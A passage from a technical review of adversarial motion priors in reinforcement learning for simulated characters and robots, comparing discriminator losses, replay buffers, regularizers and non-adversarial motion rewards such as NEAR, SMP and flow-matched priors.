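Bounding the loss removes some of the distance information that makes a Wasserstein critic attractive. For two points a distance $d$ apart and a slope of at most 1, HumanMimic's loss can register a gap of at most $2\tanh(\eta d/2)$. At $\eta = 0.5$, this limit is 0.10 for $d = 0.2$, 0.92 for $d = 2$, and 2.00 for both $d = 20$ and $d = 40$. The loss therefore measures distance when the policy is close to the reference but behaves like a classifier when it is far away, where a critic should help most. A smaller $\eta$ extends the useful range but lets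 the scores fall further, into the region where the exponential flattens the reward.

WASABI's normalization loses less information, but it allows a single extreme score to produce an extreme reward. *AMP*'s map never gives a reward above 1 per step, while a normalized score 10 standard deviations above the mean gives a reward of 10. HumanMimic's exponential amplifies high scores even more. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) tries to limit the scores differently, by comparing a trained network with a fixed one that keeps its output from growing too large. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) also derives its reward from optimal transport.

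An unbounded score can reward the policy for overshooting the reference. With reference motion at 0 and policy motion at −2, the critics $D(x) = x$ and $D(x) = -|x|$ are equally good, because they agree at both points. The second scores perfect imitation highest, but the first scores motion at +5 above the reference. If $x$ were walking speed, a policy that started out too slow could get more reward by walking much too fast than by matching the reference. Further training would correct the critic once the policy produced such motion, but a frozen critic would keep rewarding it. WASABI's penalty reduces the incentive to overshoot by flattening the critic at the reference data, whereas a penalty that aims for a slope of 1 between the reference and policy data does not.

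The slope limit restrains exploits that rely on small changes. If a critic scores a familiar transition at −3, it can score a transition 0.1 units away at no more than −2.9. An unconstrained discriminator could give the second transition a very high score. The protection weakens with distance and holds only to the extent that training enforces the limit.

Neither WASABI nor HumanMimic measures exploitation. WASABI reports independent measures of motion quality but not the critic's scores for the same motions. HumanMimic reports the scores and style rewards but relies on visual judgments of the gaits. The stand-up policy trained with a least-squares discriminator is the most suspicious case in either study, because it ended up further from the demonstrations than a robot that never moved. If it earned more style reward than standing still would have, it was exploiting the discriminator. If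 both earned zero, the clipped reward did not favor either behavior.

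## Replay buffers, update rates and limits on the discriminator

A discriminator that trains only on the policy's latest motion may learn accidental features of that batch and stop rejecting mistakes the policy made earlier. AMP reduces both risks with a replay buffer, which keeps motion from earlier versions of the policy. Engineers can also slow the discriminator's training, or restrict how much detail it uses and how confident it becomes. Such restrictions matter especially when there are few recorded clips, because a replay buffer adds no variety to the recordings.

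### How a replay buffer works

Each iteration in *AMP* adds 4,096 transitions to a buffer that holds 100,000. If new transitions replace the oldest ones, a full buffer covers the last 24 iterations, or almost an hour of simulated motion. For each discriminator step, the program draws 256 transitions from the buffer and labels them all as policy motion. On average, about 10 come from the current policy.

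Peng and colleagues explain that the replay buffer keeps the discriminator from overfitting to the most recent batch. A single batch can be unrepresentative. If episodes last 20 seconds, 4,096 steps make up only about seven episodes, and the character might turn left in most of them. A discriminator trained on this batch alone could lower its loss by giving left turns a low score.

The buffer should also slow the discriminator's forgetting. Without one, the twitch from the earlier example drops out of the discriminator's training data once the policy abandons it. The twitch's score can then rise again, and the policy may return to it.

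Now suppose there is a buffer, and the policy twitches in half of its transitions for 10 iterations, then stops. Twitches then make up about 20 percent of the buffer, or about 50 of the 256 transitions in each batch. They keep lowering the discriminator's score for twitching until newer motion has replaced the last of them, about 24 iterations after the policy stops.

This is short compared with training runs of 24,000 iterations or more, so AMP's buffer protects against quick relapses but not slow ones. Keeping all past motion would not help much either, because by the end of a 24,000-iteration run the same twitches would make up 0.02 percent of the data, or one example in every 19 batches.

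A bigger buffer doesn't necessarily hold older motion, because newer simulators collect more motion per iteration. *PMP*, for example, lists a buffer ten times the size of AMP's but runs 4,096 simulations in parallel.

| Setting | AMP | PMP |
|---|---|---|
| New transitions per iteration | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Buffer size | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Iterations in a full buffer | 24 | 15 |
| Discriminator batch size | 256 | 4,096 |

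The third row assumes that the program stores every transition. If it stored a random 1 percent of them, PMP's buffer would cover about 1,500 iterations, so the storage rule can matter more than the buffer's size. Escontrela and colleagues collected 126,720 transitions per iteration, which would completely overwrite a buffer of AMP's size each iteration.

*AMP* does not show how much the replay buffer contributes, because its ablations removed only the gradient penalty and the velocity features. Luo and colleagues got mixed results with a buffer of all past policy data, but this is only indirect evidence, because they used no motion capture and their buffer kept data for far longer than AMP's.

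### The cost of training on old motion

A discriminator trained from a buffer compares the reference data with a mixture of past policies. If $d^{\mathcal{B}}$ is the distribution of motion in the buffer, the ideal classifier becomes

$$D^* = \frac{d^{\mathcal{M}}}{d^{\mathcal{M}} + d^{\mathcal{B}}}$$

and the reward no longer measures the divergence between the reference data and the current policy. Take the clip that is half crouching and half rolling, and suppose the policy has just reached the right balance while the buffer still contains 90 percent crouching. GAIL's ideal reward should now be equal for both movements, but with the buffer it is still about four times as high for rolling, so the policy moves past the right balance toward too much rolling.

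The Dirac-GAN shows how this delay affects stability. Suppose the discriminator trains on the generator's past positions, which are $\tau$ old on average. For a short delay, their average is about $\theta - \tau\, d\theta/dt$, and the discriminator's equation becomes

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = -c\,\theta - (\gamma - c^2\tau)\,\psi$$

The delay therefore cancels part of the gradient penalty $\gamma$. Without a penalty, the delay makes the generator spiral away from the solution instead of circling it at a constant distance. This calculation applies only near the solution, and a buffer's variety may stabilize real training in ways that a one-parameter model leaves out. Still, the calculation suggests that a replay buffer is no substitute for a gradient penalty and may increase the need for one.

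In principle, the program could correct the bias by weighting each stored transition by $d^{\pi}/d^{\mathcal{B}}$, which favors transitions that the current policy is likely to produce. Another classifier would have to estimate this ratio. AMP has no such correction, but its tight limit on policy updates should keep the bias small, since policies a few iterations apart behave similarly.

### Reusing old motion to train the policy

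In AMP, only the discriminator trains on old motion, because PPO updates the policy with fresh data. *Adversarial Priors Unleashed with Soft Actor Critic* (Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner, 2025) reports preliminary experiments in which the policy also trains on old motion. They replaced PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. A simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, learned to walk and trot from retargeted dog recordings, and they ran each method with three random seeds.

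SAC achieved higher and steadier imitation scores than PPO. With PPO, the hind legs moved out of step and the feet lifted unevenly. Lessa and colleagues conclude that discriminator-based imitation benefits from reusing experience.

The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. The imitation score is the average of the discriminator's signal, so a higher score may mean better motion or a more lenient discriminator. The gait descriptions are more independent, but they don't show that data reuse caused the improvement, because SAC also differs from PPO in how it explores and how it updates the policy. Training SAC with buffers of different sizes would be a better test.

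Off-policy training can also use outdated rewards. If the buffer stores rewards along with transitions, a twitch that once scored 0.8 keeps its GAIL reward of 1.61 even after the discriminator lowers its score to 0.05, which would give a reward of about 0.05. The value function would then continue to predict high returns for an exploit that the current discriminator scores low. The program can avoid this by recomputing the reward with the current discriminator whenever it draws a stored transition.

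### Balancing discriminator and policy updates

How far the discriminator moves between policy updates depends on its learning rate and the number of steps it takes. For small steps the two are roughly interchangeable, so ten steps at a rate of $10^{-5}$ change the weights about as much as one step at $10^{-4}$, although the ten steps average over more samples.

For tasks such as walking to a target, AMP uses a step size of $10^{-5}$ for the discriminator and $4 \times 10^{-6}$ for the policy. Its list of settings omits the number of discriminator steps per iteration, so readers can't tell from the step sizes alone how fast the discriminator learns relative to the policy. The right balance also depends on the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues recommend extra steps for a Wasserstein critic, while Orsini and colleagues found that their unregularized classifiers did best when they learned slowly.

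SJTU MVASL Robotics' *Adversarial Motion Prior (AMP)*, the manual for a robot learning module, recommends updating the two networks at similar frequencies and keeping the discriminator's accuracy around 50 to 70 percent. It reports no experiments to support these numbers.

Accuracy is easy to monitor but can be misleading, because it measures only which side of the boundary a score falls on. In the earlier worked example, AMP's gradient penalty reduced the scores to ±0.004 for a difference of 0.2 between policy and reference. The discriminator is 100 percent accurate there, but the policy still earns a reward of 0.748. An accuracy of 50 percent could mean excellent imitation or a discriminator that has learned nothing.

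Gradient-norm clipping limits the size of individual steps. It differs from a gradient penalty because it acts on the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. If this gradient is longer than a chosen maximum, the program shortens it to that maximum and keeps its direction. With a maximum of 1, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to 1, and one of length 0.5 is unchanged. Clipping protects the discriminator from an occasional extreme batch, for example after a simulation error, but it does little against overconfidence that builds up over many small steps.

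### Weight decay, label smoothing and logit regularization

Weight decay adds a penalty on the sum of the squared network weights to the loss, so training favors large weights only if they improve classification enough to offset the penalty. *PMP* uses it to keep the discriminators from overfitting to limited reference data, with a coefficient of 0.0001, compared with 5 for the classification loss.

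In the linear example, weight decay has the same form as a gradient penalty, because the discriminator's only weight is also its slope. At PMP's relative strength, weight decay would leave the scores at ±0.999, whereas AMP's gradient penalty gives ±0.004. Its effect in a deep network is harder to predict because the slope depends on the product of the layers' weights. Ignoring the constant terms, shrinking every weight in a three-layer network by 10 percent lowers the slope by 27 percent. In Orsini and colleagues' comparison, weight decay did about as well as a gradient penalty.

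Label smoothing of 0.1 changes a sigmoid discriminator's targets from 1 to 0.9 for reference motion and from 0 to 0.1 for policy motion. If the ideal discriminator outputs $p$ without smoothing, it outputs $0.1 + 0.8p$ with smoothing. GAIL's reward under this ideal discriminator then lies between 0.11 and 2.30, which limits the reward the policy can get from an exploit. But smoothing does not make the discriminator rank failed attempts. If the discriminator can separate the two sets perfectly, it still lowers its loss by giving all policy motion the same score, now 0.1.

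Logit regularization penalizes the square of the logit $x$. For a policy transition, the cross-entropy loss with this penalty is $\log(1+e^x) + \kappa x^2$. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as $x$ goes to minus infinity. With $\kappa = 0.05$, the loss is lowest at $x = -1.6$, where $D$ is 0.16. The penalty again limits the discriminator's confidence and has little influence on which details it uses.

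The reward map can undo the benefit of these limits. SJTU MVASL Robotics recommends label smoothing of up to 0.2, but its reward has a minimum of −0.1. With the default settings, and with reference motion scoring 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, every score below about 0.3 earns this minimum. Making the discriminator less confident would not change the policy's reward in that range, and since that reward is negative, the policy could benefit from ending the episode early.

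### The variational discriminator bottleneck

A more elaborate approach limits how much information about the motion reaches the classifier. In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) added an encoder network that maps each state $s$ to a 128-dimensional Gaussian distribution $E(z|s)$. A classifier with a single linear unit then labels the motion using only a random sample $z$ from that distribution. They call the imitation learning version VAIL.

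Noise alone would not be enough, because the encoder could place reference and policy motion so far apart that the noise hardly mattered. The method therefore imposes a constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(E(z|s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)\right] \le I_c$$

The average is over equal amounts of reference and policy motion. The KL divergence measures how far each bell curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. The average is zero when every motion has this standard encoding, which gives the classifier no information. It is also an upper bound on the mutual information between $s$ and $z$, the amount of information $z$ contains about the motion.

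For motion imitation, the limit $I_c$ is 0.5. If the encoder uses one dimension and keeps the variance at 1, the divergence is half the squared mean, so the encoder can center reference motion at +1 and policy motion at −1. The two bell curves overlap, and the best classifier is right 84 percent of the time. Narrower curves can raise this to about 90 percent within the same limit. When Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to dance, the accuracy of the discriminator with this limit settled at around 80 percent, while that of GAIL's discriminator quickly became almost perfect.

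To enforce the constraint, the program adds $\beta(\mathrm{KL} - I_c)$ to the loss, where KL is the average divergence, and adjusts the multiplier $\beta$ after each discriminator step:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \beta + 10^{-5}\,(\mathrm{KL} - I_c)\right)$$

If the encoding carries more information than the limit allows, $\beta$ rises and the next updates compress the encoding more, and if it carries less, $\beta$ falls. Fixed multipliers worked less well. Small ones had almost no effect, and large ones sped up early learning but led to worse final motion.

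The reward is GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$, computed at the mean of the bell curve so that the random draw adds no noise. Peng and colleagues also prove that, with a small enough $I_c$, certain coefficients in an image generator's gradient stay above a positive minimum. The gradient can still be zero, because these coefficients multiply the encoder's slope, which can be zero. An encoder that maps all policy motion to −1 and all reference motion to +1 satisfies the constraint in the example above but gives the policy a constant reward.

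### Results with and without a gradient penalty

VAIL performed much better in practice than this loophole suggests. Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid on one clip per skill, with three random seeds. The table shows the average joint rotation error in radians.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with input noise | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
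| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL with gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Motion tracking | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

On average across the five skills, the gradient penalty lowered GAIL's error by 31 percent, the bottleneck by 61 percent, and the two together by 68 percent. The penalty made VAIL's backflip slightly worse, but by less than the variation between seeds.

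The errors depend on both motion quality and whether the character falls. If its torso touches the ground, the rest of the test counts as an error of $\pi$, the largest possible. A policy with an error of 0.2 until it falls four fifths of the way through the test would score 0.79, slightly worse than GAIL's backflip. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fewer falls.

The penalty applied only to reference motion and had a weight of 1. Peng and colleagues also tried penalizing both reference and generated samples, which performed worse, although they give no figures. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' ADD experiments, where a penalty on policy samples was clearly better. The two methods have very different discriminators, so the best place for the penalty may depend on the rest of the system.

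Unlike AMP's discriminator, VAIL's also receives the phase, which is how far the character should have progressed through the clip, and its weights change with the phase. Performance was worst without the phase information, especially on complex skills. A collection of unsorted clips has no common phase, so AMP cannot use this design. *AMP* dropped both the phase and the bottleneck, so its results do not show whether the bottleneck would help an ordinary AMP discriminator.

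The bottleneck may also make learned rewards easier to reuse. Peng and colleagues tested this in simple two-dimensional mazes with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which separates a reusable reward from the rest of the discriminator. They learned a reward in one maze, then used it to train new policies in a mirrored version. In the harder maze, the average return was about zero with the gradient penalty alone, 74 with the bottleneck alone and 157 with both, against 153 for the expert. Encoder noise without the information limit gave 62, and results varied widely between runs, so most of the benefit of the bottleneck alone may have come from the noise.

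### When there are only a few clips

The dog canter clip in *AMP* has about 13 transitions, so each one appears roughly 20 times in every batch of 256 reference samples. A replay buffer of any size doesn't change this. PMP also keeps a store of 200,000 reference transitions, but filling one from a short clip would only repeat the same motion.

Weight decay addresses overfitting more directly, because memorizing individual transitions usually takes large weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes it harder for the discriminator to rely on a single accidental detail. The example configuration from SJTU MVASL Robotics uses a dropout rate of 0.1. Label smoothing, logit regularization and slower updates mainly reduce the effect of overfitting on the scores. With them, an overfitted discriminator would still score another good stride by the same dog lower than the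 training clip, but by a smaller margin.

The bottleneck should encourage the discriminator to ignore irrelevant details, but it does not rule out memorization. The encoder may use a lot of detail to determine whether a transition is one of the 13 in the clip, but the answer is yes or no, so encoding it takes at most one bit. A limit of 0.5 nats, or about 0.7 bits, makes that answer less certain but does not prevent the encoder from memorizing the clip to find it. VAIL learned from single clips of about 100 samples, but Peng and colleagues measured its error against those same clips, so the results do not show whether its discriminator would have accepted a second recording of the same skill.

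## Motion rewards without an adversarial classifier

Gradient penalties, critics and replay buffers are all used to stabilize adversarial training between the policy and the discriminator. Removing the adversarial training is a more direct test of whether it causes the problems. AMP's discriminator can saturate because it is a classifier, and its reward keeps changing because it never stops training. Either property could be responsible. NEAR (Diwan et al.) and score-matching motion priors (SMP) avoid both by learning from the recordings alone and freezing the learned model before policy training starts. Flow-matched motion priors (FMP) drop the classifier but refit the reward after every batch of policy motion. All three methods should help if the classifier is the main cause, but FMP should not help if the main cause is the changing reward.

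### NEAR's energy function

Diwan and colleagues add random noise to recorded transitions and train a network to find the way back. The network outputs a single number, the energy $e$, which is high near the recordings. For a recorded transition $x$ and a noisy copy $x'$, training pushes the slope of the energy toward

$$\nabla_{x'}\, e(x', \sigma) = \frac{x - x'}{\sigma^2}$$

This slope points from the noisy copy to the original, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The network trains on standardized features with 50 noise levels between 20 and 0.01. The heavy noise produces training samples far from the recordings, so the energy should keep rising toward the recordings even where an untrained policy starts, whereas a classifier can be flat anywhere outside its boundary.

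Policy training begins at the highest noise level. It moves to the next lower level when the average return has risen by a set percentage, and moves back up if the return falls by the same percentage. Diwan and colleagues call this annealing and intend it to give broad guidance first and more focused guidance later. However, they define the energy at each noise level as one shared function divided by the noise, $e(x,\sigma) = e(x)/\sigma$. Moving down a level therefore multiplies every energy by about 1.17 and never changes which of two transitions scores higher.

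This may be why annealing made little difference to walking and running. In walking, the pose error was 0.51 metres with annealing and 0.49 with the noise fixed at 9.21. In running it was 0.62 either way. For a held crane pose, annealing lowered the error from 1.38 to 0.94, but the standard deviation between runs without annealing was 0.8.

The policy's reward also changes during training, even though the network is frozen. The program subtracts a baseline taken from the last three policy iterations, divides by 10 and applies a hyperbolic tangent. The same transition therefore receives a lower reward as the policy improves, and transitions far below the baseline all receive nearly −1. Diwan and colleagues found that the return often dropped when the noise level changed late in training.

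### NEAR compared with AMP

Diwan and colleagues trained each method five times on each of six motions, without a task reward. The table gives jerk at the pelvis in m/s³. Jerk should be close to the recordings' value rather than as low as possible.

| Motion (clips) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Jerk, NEAR | Jerk, AMP | Jerk, recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 361 | 736 | 130 |
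| Running (26) | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 1,298 | 1,560 | 514 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 11 | 30 | 72 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 47 | 19 | 49 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 190 | 354 | 80 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 287 | 278 | 274 |

NEAR's clearest success is walking, where it halved AMP's jerk and came much closer to the recorded speed, at 1.25 metres per second against 1.31. The equal pose errors are less informative because Diwan and colleagues average the distance to all 74 clips, so a perfect copy of one clip would still score well above zero.

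Low jerk can also mean that the character hardly moves. In the punch, NEAR's jerk was less than a sixth of the recordings' value. In the mummy walk, its speed was 0.33 metres per second, compared with 0.73 in the recording. The standard deviation of NEAR's speed was 0.40, so the character probably hardly moved in some runs.

The variation between runs is the result hardest to reconcile with the idea that adversarial training causes the instability. NEAR's pose error varied more than AMP's on five of the six motions. When Diwan and colleagues added a reward for moving forward and staying upright, the standard deviation for walking fell from 0.15 to 0.02, so the variation was not inherent to the task. They suggest that a constant component in the reward offsets the changes that annealing introduces.

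NEAR compared least favorably with AMP on the single clips. Diwan and colleagues explain that an energy function has to capture the whole distribution of the data, whereas a discriminator only has to tell two sets apart. A discriminator also keeps training on the policy's current behavior, so it need not be accurate everywhere at once. Adversarial training therefore has a benefit as well as a drawback, and the benefit may be largest when recordings are scarce.

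With a task reward, NEAR looked better. Its return for reaching a target while running was 1.74, against −0.15 for AMP. On a task that combined reaching with punching, AMP had a slightly higher return, 3.85 against 3.60, and was much more consistent.

All the motion measurements come from the 20 highest-reward trajectories out of several thousand starts. This selection can hide frequent failures in either method. It would reveal an exploit if the highest-reward motions were bad, but Diwan and colleagues do not compare the energies of good and bad motions, so they do not test for exploitation directly.

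### A diffusion model as the reward

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data and can generate new samples by doing so repeatedly. Theirs trains on windows of ten frames of recorded motion. To score a window $x$ of policy motion, the program mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon$$

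Here $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level $i$ rises. The frozen model then predicts the noise from the mixture. If the policy's motion is unlike the recordings, the model mistakes part of the difference for noise, and its prediction is wrong. The reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{w}{3}\sum_{i \in \{8,15,22\}} \frac{\|\hat\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i\|^2}{\mu_i}\right)$$

where $\hat\epsilon_i$ is the prediction, $w$ sets the strength and $\mu_i$ is a running mean of the error at that noise level.

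Suppose all the recordings sit at a single point and the policy's motion is a distance $d$ away. The best possible model has a squared error of $d^2\,\bar\alpha_i/(1-\bar\alpha_i)$. At low noise levels, small flaws produce large errors, and Mu and colleagues found these levels very sensitive to jitter. Higher noise levels are more reliable for motion far from the recordings, but they hide detail. Mu and colleagues use three fixed noise levels out of 50 because drawing a level at random made the reward too erratic for reinforcement learning.

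The running mean keeps the exponential from saturating. At $\bar\alpha_i = 0.5$, motions at distances of 10 and 20 have errors of 100 and 400. With $w = 1$ and no normalization, both rewards would be practically zero. If the running mean is 250, they are 0.67 and 0.20. As in NEAR, the policy therefore receives the frozen model's scores on a scale that shifts during training.

On six single clips, with three seeds each, SMP and AMP had the same average tracking error of 0.046 metres. SMP was better at running, AMP was better at the backflip and the spin kick, and they tied on the cartwheel. Peng, AMP's first author, is also an author of *SMP*, so the AMP baseline was probably implemented well. SMP's results show that a frozen reward can work with very little data, so NEAR's trouble with single clips probably comes from its own design. The equal averages also show that removing adversarial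 training brought no general gain in motion quality.

The differences were larger when the policy had a task. The table gives task returns on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | No style reward | AMP | Frozen AMP discriminator | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Reaching a target | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Matching a target speed | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

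The recordings for the first three tasks contained only running, yet SMP's policies learned to jump out of the ball's way. Mu and colleagues suggest that AMP became unstable because dodging differs so much from the recordings. However, training one policy took 11.5 hours with SMP, compared with 6.2 with AMP.

### A frozen discriminator put to the test

*ASE* reused a frozen discriminator but did not test how well this works without a pretrained controller to restrain the policy. Mu and colleagues tested this by training a policy and a discriminator together with AMP, freezing the discriminator, and using it to train new policies from scratch on the same task.

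In one experiment, the character had to reach a target in one of twelve styles, such as a chicken walk or a walk with the arms spread like an aeroplane. A separate classifier, trained on the recordings, tested whether the motion had the intended style. Ordinary AMP and SMP both averaged 96 percent on this test, while the frozen discriminator averaged 21 percent. For the aeroplane style, policies trained with the frozen discriminator reached 0.871 of the maximum task return but never showed the style.

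A flat frozen reward could also make a policy fail in this way. But Mu and colleagues observed that the discriminator's accuracy fell as the new policies trained, so it classified more and more of their motion as recorded. Accuracy would also fall if the motion were becoming authentic, but the separate classifier shows that it mostly was not. This is the best evidence of exploitation in motion imitation, because it checks the discriminator's classifications against those of an independent classifier.

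The frozen discriminator harmed some motions more than others. On single clips, it raised the error from 0.028 to 0.044 metres for walking and from 0.049 to 0.324 metres for the spin kick. For some styles, results varied so widely between runs that a few policies must have learned the style almost perfectly while others missed it. The outcome may depend on whether a new policy happens to produce motion during training that the discriminator can still score accurately, as Luo and colleagues' work on forgetting would suggest.

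### Can a policy exploit a frozen motion prior?

SMP's diffusion model is also frozen, so freezing alone cannot explain the discriminator's failure. Unlike the discriminator, the diffusion model never depended on a policy, so it does not go out of date when the policy changes.

A denoising model's reward can still be wrong. The noise in its training samples is independent across features, so those samples may rarely resemble a policy's coordinated errors, such as a foot that slides smoothly for half a second. If the model happens to give such a motion a low denoising error, no later training will correct this, and PPO can find it at any point in training. A smooth reward does not help much, because it can still peak in the wrong place.

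A frozen prior is also biased, even when the model is perfect. Suppose the recordings vary along one feature in a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At $\bar\alpha_i = 0.5$, the best model's expected error for policy motion at $x$ is $0.25 + 0.25x^2$. A policy that always performs the average motion has an error of 0.25, while one that reproduces the full variety of the recordings averages 0.5, so the reward favours the average motion. This is mode collapse rather than exploitation, since the average motion may look natural. AMP's reward, by contrast, falls for motion that the policy overuses. A varied task can restore some of the lost variety. For example, SMP's character switches between walking, jogging and running when it has to follow a changing target speed.

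The style experiment is a limited check for exploits. SMP reached at least 97 percent accuracy on eleven of the twelve styles. On skipping, it reached only 65 percent, compared with 99 for AMP, although the task return was high. The policy may have found motion that the diffusion model wrongly accepts, or the style label may not have steered the general model strongly enough toward skipping. The accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

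### Priors that depend on the task

AMP and SMP each use the same reference data regardless of what the character is supposed to do. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* argues that this gives the policy conflicting guidance, for example when walking clips influence a character that needs to run to a distant target. Its method, CMP, learns which recordings suit each situation. It treats policy motion with a positive advantage as relevant to the situation in which it occurred, and a second loss term links each situation to real recordings. The resulting relevance scores weight the recordings used to train a small additional network, which adjusts AMP's logit or SMP's noise prediction.

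The researchers tested CMP on both priors with three seeds. The table gives task returns, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task | AMP | AMP with CMP | SMP | SMP with CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 408 | 467 | 376 | 437 |
| Steering | 299 | 480 | 496 | 512 |
| Following a path | 184 | 302 | 252 | 268 |
| Dodging a ball | 424 | 458 | 447 | 471 |
| Dribbling a ball | 319 | 456 | 458 | 466 |

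Without CMP, SMP beat AMP on four of the five tasks. With CMP, AMP was ahead on two and trailed by at most 32 points on the others. AMP with CMP still trains a discriminator against the policy, so much of its original deficit on these tasks must have had another cause, plausibly conflicting reference motion. AMP also came much closer to SMP at dodging than it did in Mu and colleagues' experiment, but here the balls were slower and the recordings were different.

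The relevance scores do not account for all of the improvement. On dribbling, the additional network with equal weights for all recordings raised AMP's return from 319 to 441, about nine tenths of the full gain. On dodging, it added only 6 points of the full 34-point gain. The scores helped more clearly when the researchers repeated every walking clip 100 times in the reference data. The return on reaching a target then fell by 11.5 percent with AMP and 2.8 percent with CMP.

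CMP could make an exploit worse, because a strange motion that earns a high return has a positive advantage, which marks it as relevant. The loss term that favours real recordings works against this, but the CMP experiments did not evaluate motion quality directly, so a higher task return might come from better guidance or from a style reward that restrains the policy less.

### Flow-matched motion priors

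*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* replaces the classifier with a score based on optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance. After each batch of policy motion, the program matches ten-frame windows from the policy with windows from the recordings. The matching is soft, so each policy window has several partners with different probabilities. From it the program derives a score

$$S(x) = A_{\mathcal{M}}(x) - A_{\pi}(x)$$

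The first term is high near recorded motion, and the second is high near the policy's own motion. Subtracting the second lowers the score of motion the policy already produces often, much as an ideal discriminator would. But the score also depends on distances, so it does not necessarily go flat when the two sets of motion are far apart.

A neural network learns to approximate this score in 128 updates per batch. Two loss terms fit the score's relative values and its slope at the policy's windows. The third, called flow matching, trains the network along straight lines from a policy window $x$ to a sampled partner $z$. At each point on the line, the slope should equal $z - x$, the direction of travel. This gives the network training samples in the region through which the policy has to improve. With $m$ as the median score of the batch and $q$ as its interquartile range, the reward is

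$$r = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-(S(x)-m)/q}}$$

The median window always earns 1, and no window can earn more than 2.

FMP and AMP were each used to train a simulated Unitree G1 to walk from one seven-second clip, with no reward for speed. When episodes started from frames of the recording, the robot walked at 0.73 metres per second with FMP and 0.48 with AMP, and with both methods its legs moved through about the same range as in the recording. When every episode started from the robot's default standing pose, the robot trained with FMP walked at 0.34 metres per second and fell in 129 of 1,024 test episodes. The robot trained with AMP never fell, but it did not walk either, and its joints moved through only 3 percent of the recorded range.

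AMP's result is consistent with an overconfident discriminator combined with a reward for survival, but standing still does not prove saturation. A simpler transport method with no classifier also stood still, from both kinds of starting pose. That method rewards closeness to an average of the matched recordings. The left leg may swing forward in one recording and back in another, so averaging the two cancels the swing. The averaged targets kept their forward speed but lost about 90 percent of their leg movement. The researchers say their results do not show that saturation alone explains AMP's behaviour.

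The experiment used one training seed and stopped at 50 million transitions. AMP's original policies needed 100 to 300 million, and FMP's speed from the standing start was only 0.005 metres per second at 30 million, so AMP might have started to walk with more training. One of the controls raises doubts about the explanation for FMP's success. With the transport score computed directly instead of approximated by a network, the policy made no forward progress from the standing pose. Either the network's smoothing helps, or differences between single runs are large.

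If the advantage holds up, it would suggest that the changing reward is not the main fault, since FMP's reward follows the policy just as AMP's does. Refitting should also let FMP correct exploits that a frozen prior would keep rewarding. The researchers did not look for exploits, but they tested the reward on unfamiliar motion by fitting the network to a robot standing still, then scoring windows from a walking robot. The network's scores correlated with the transport score at 0.90 with flow matching and 0.46 without it. With flow matching, the network therefore extrapolates the transport score well, but the test does not show whether that score ranks natural motion above unnatural motion.
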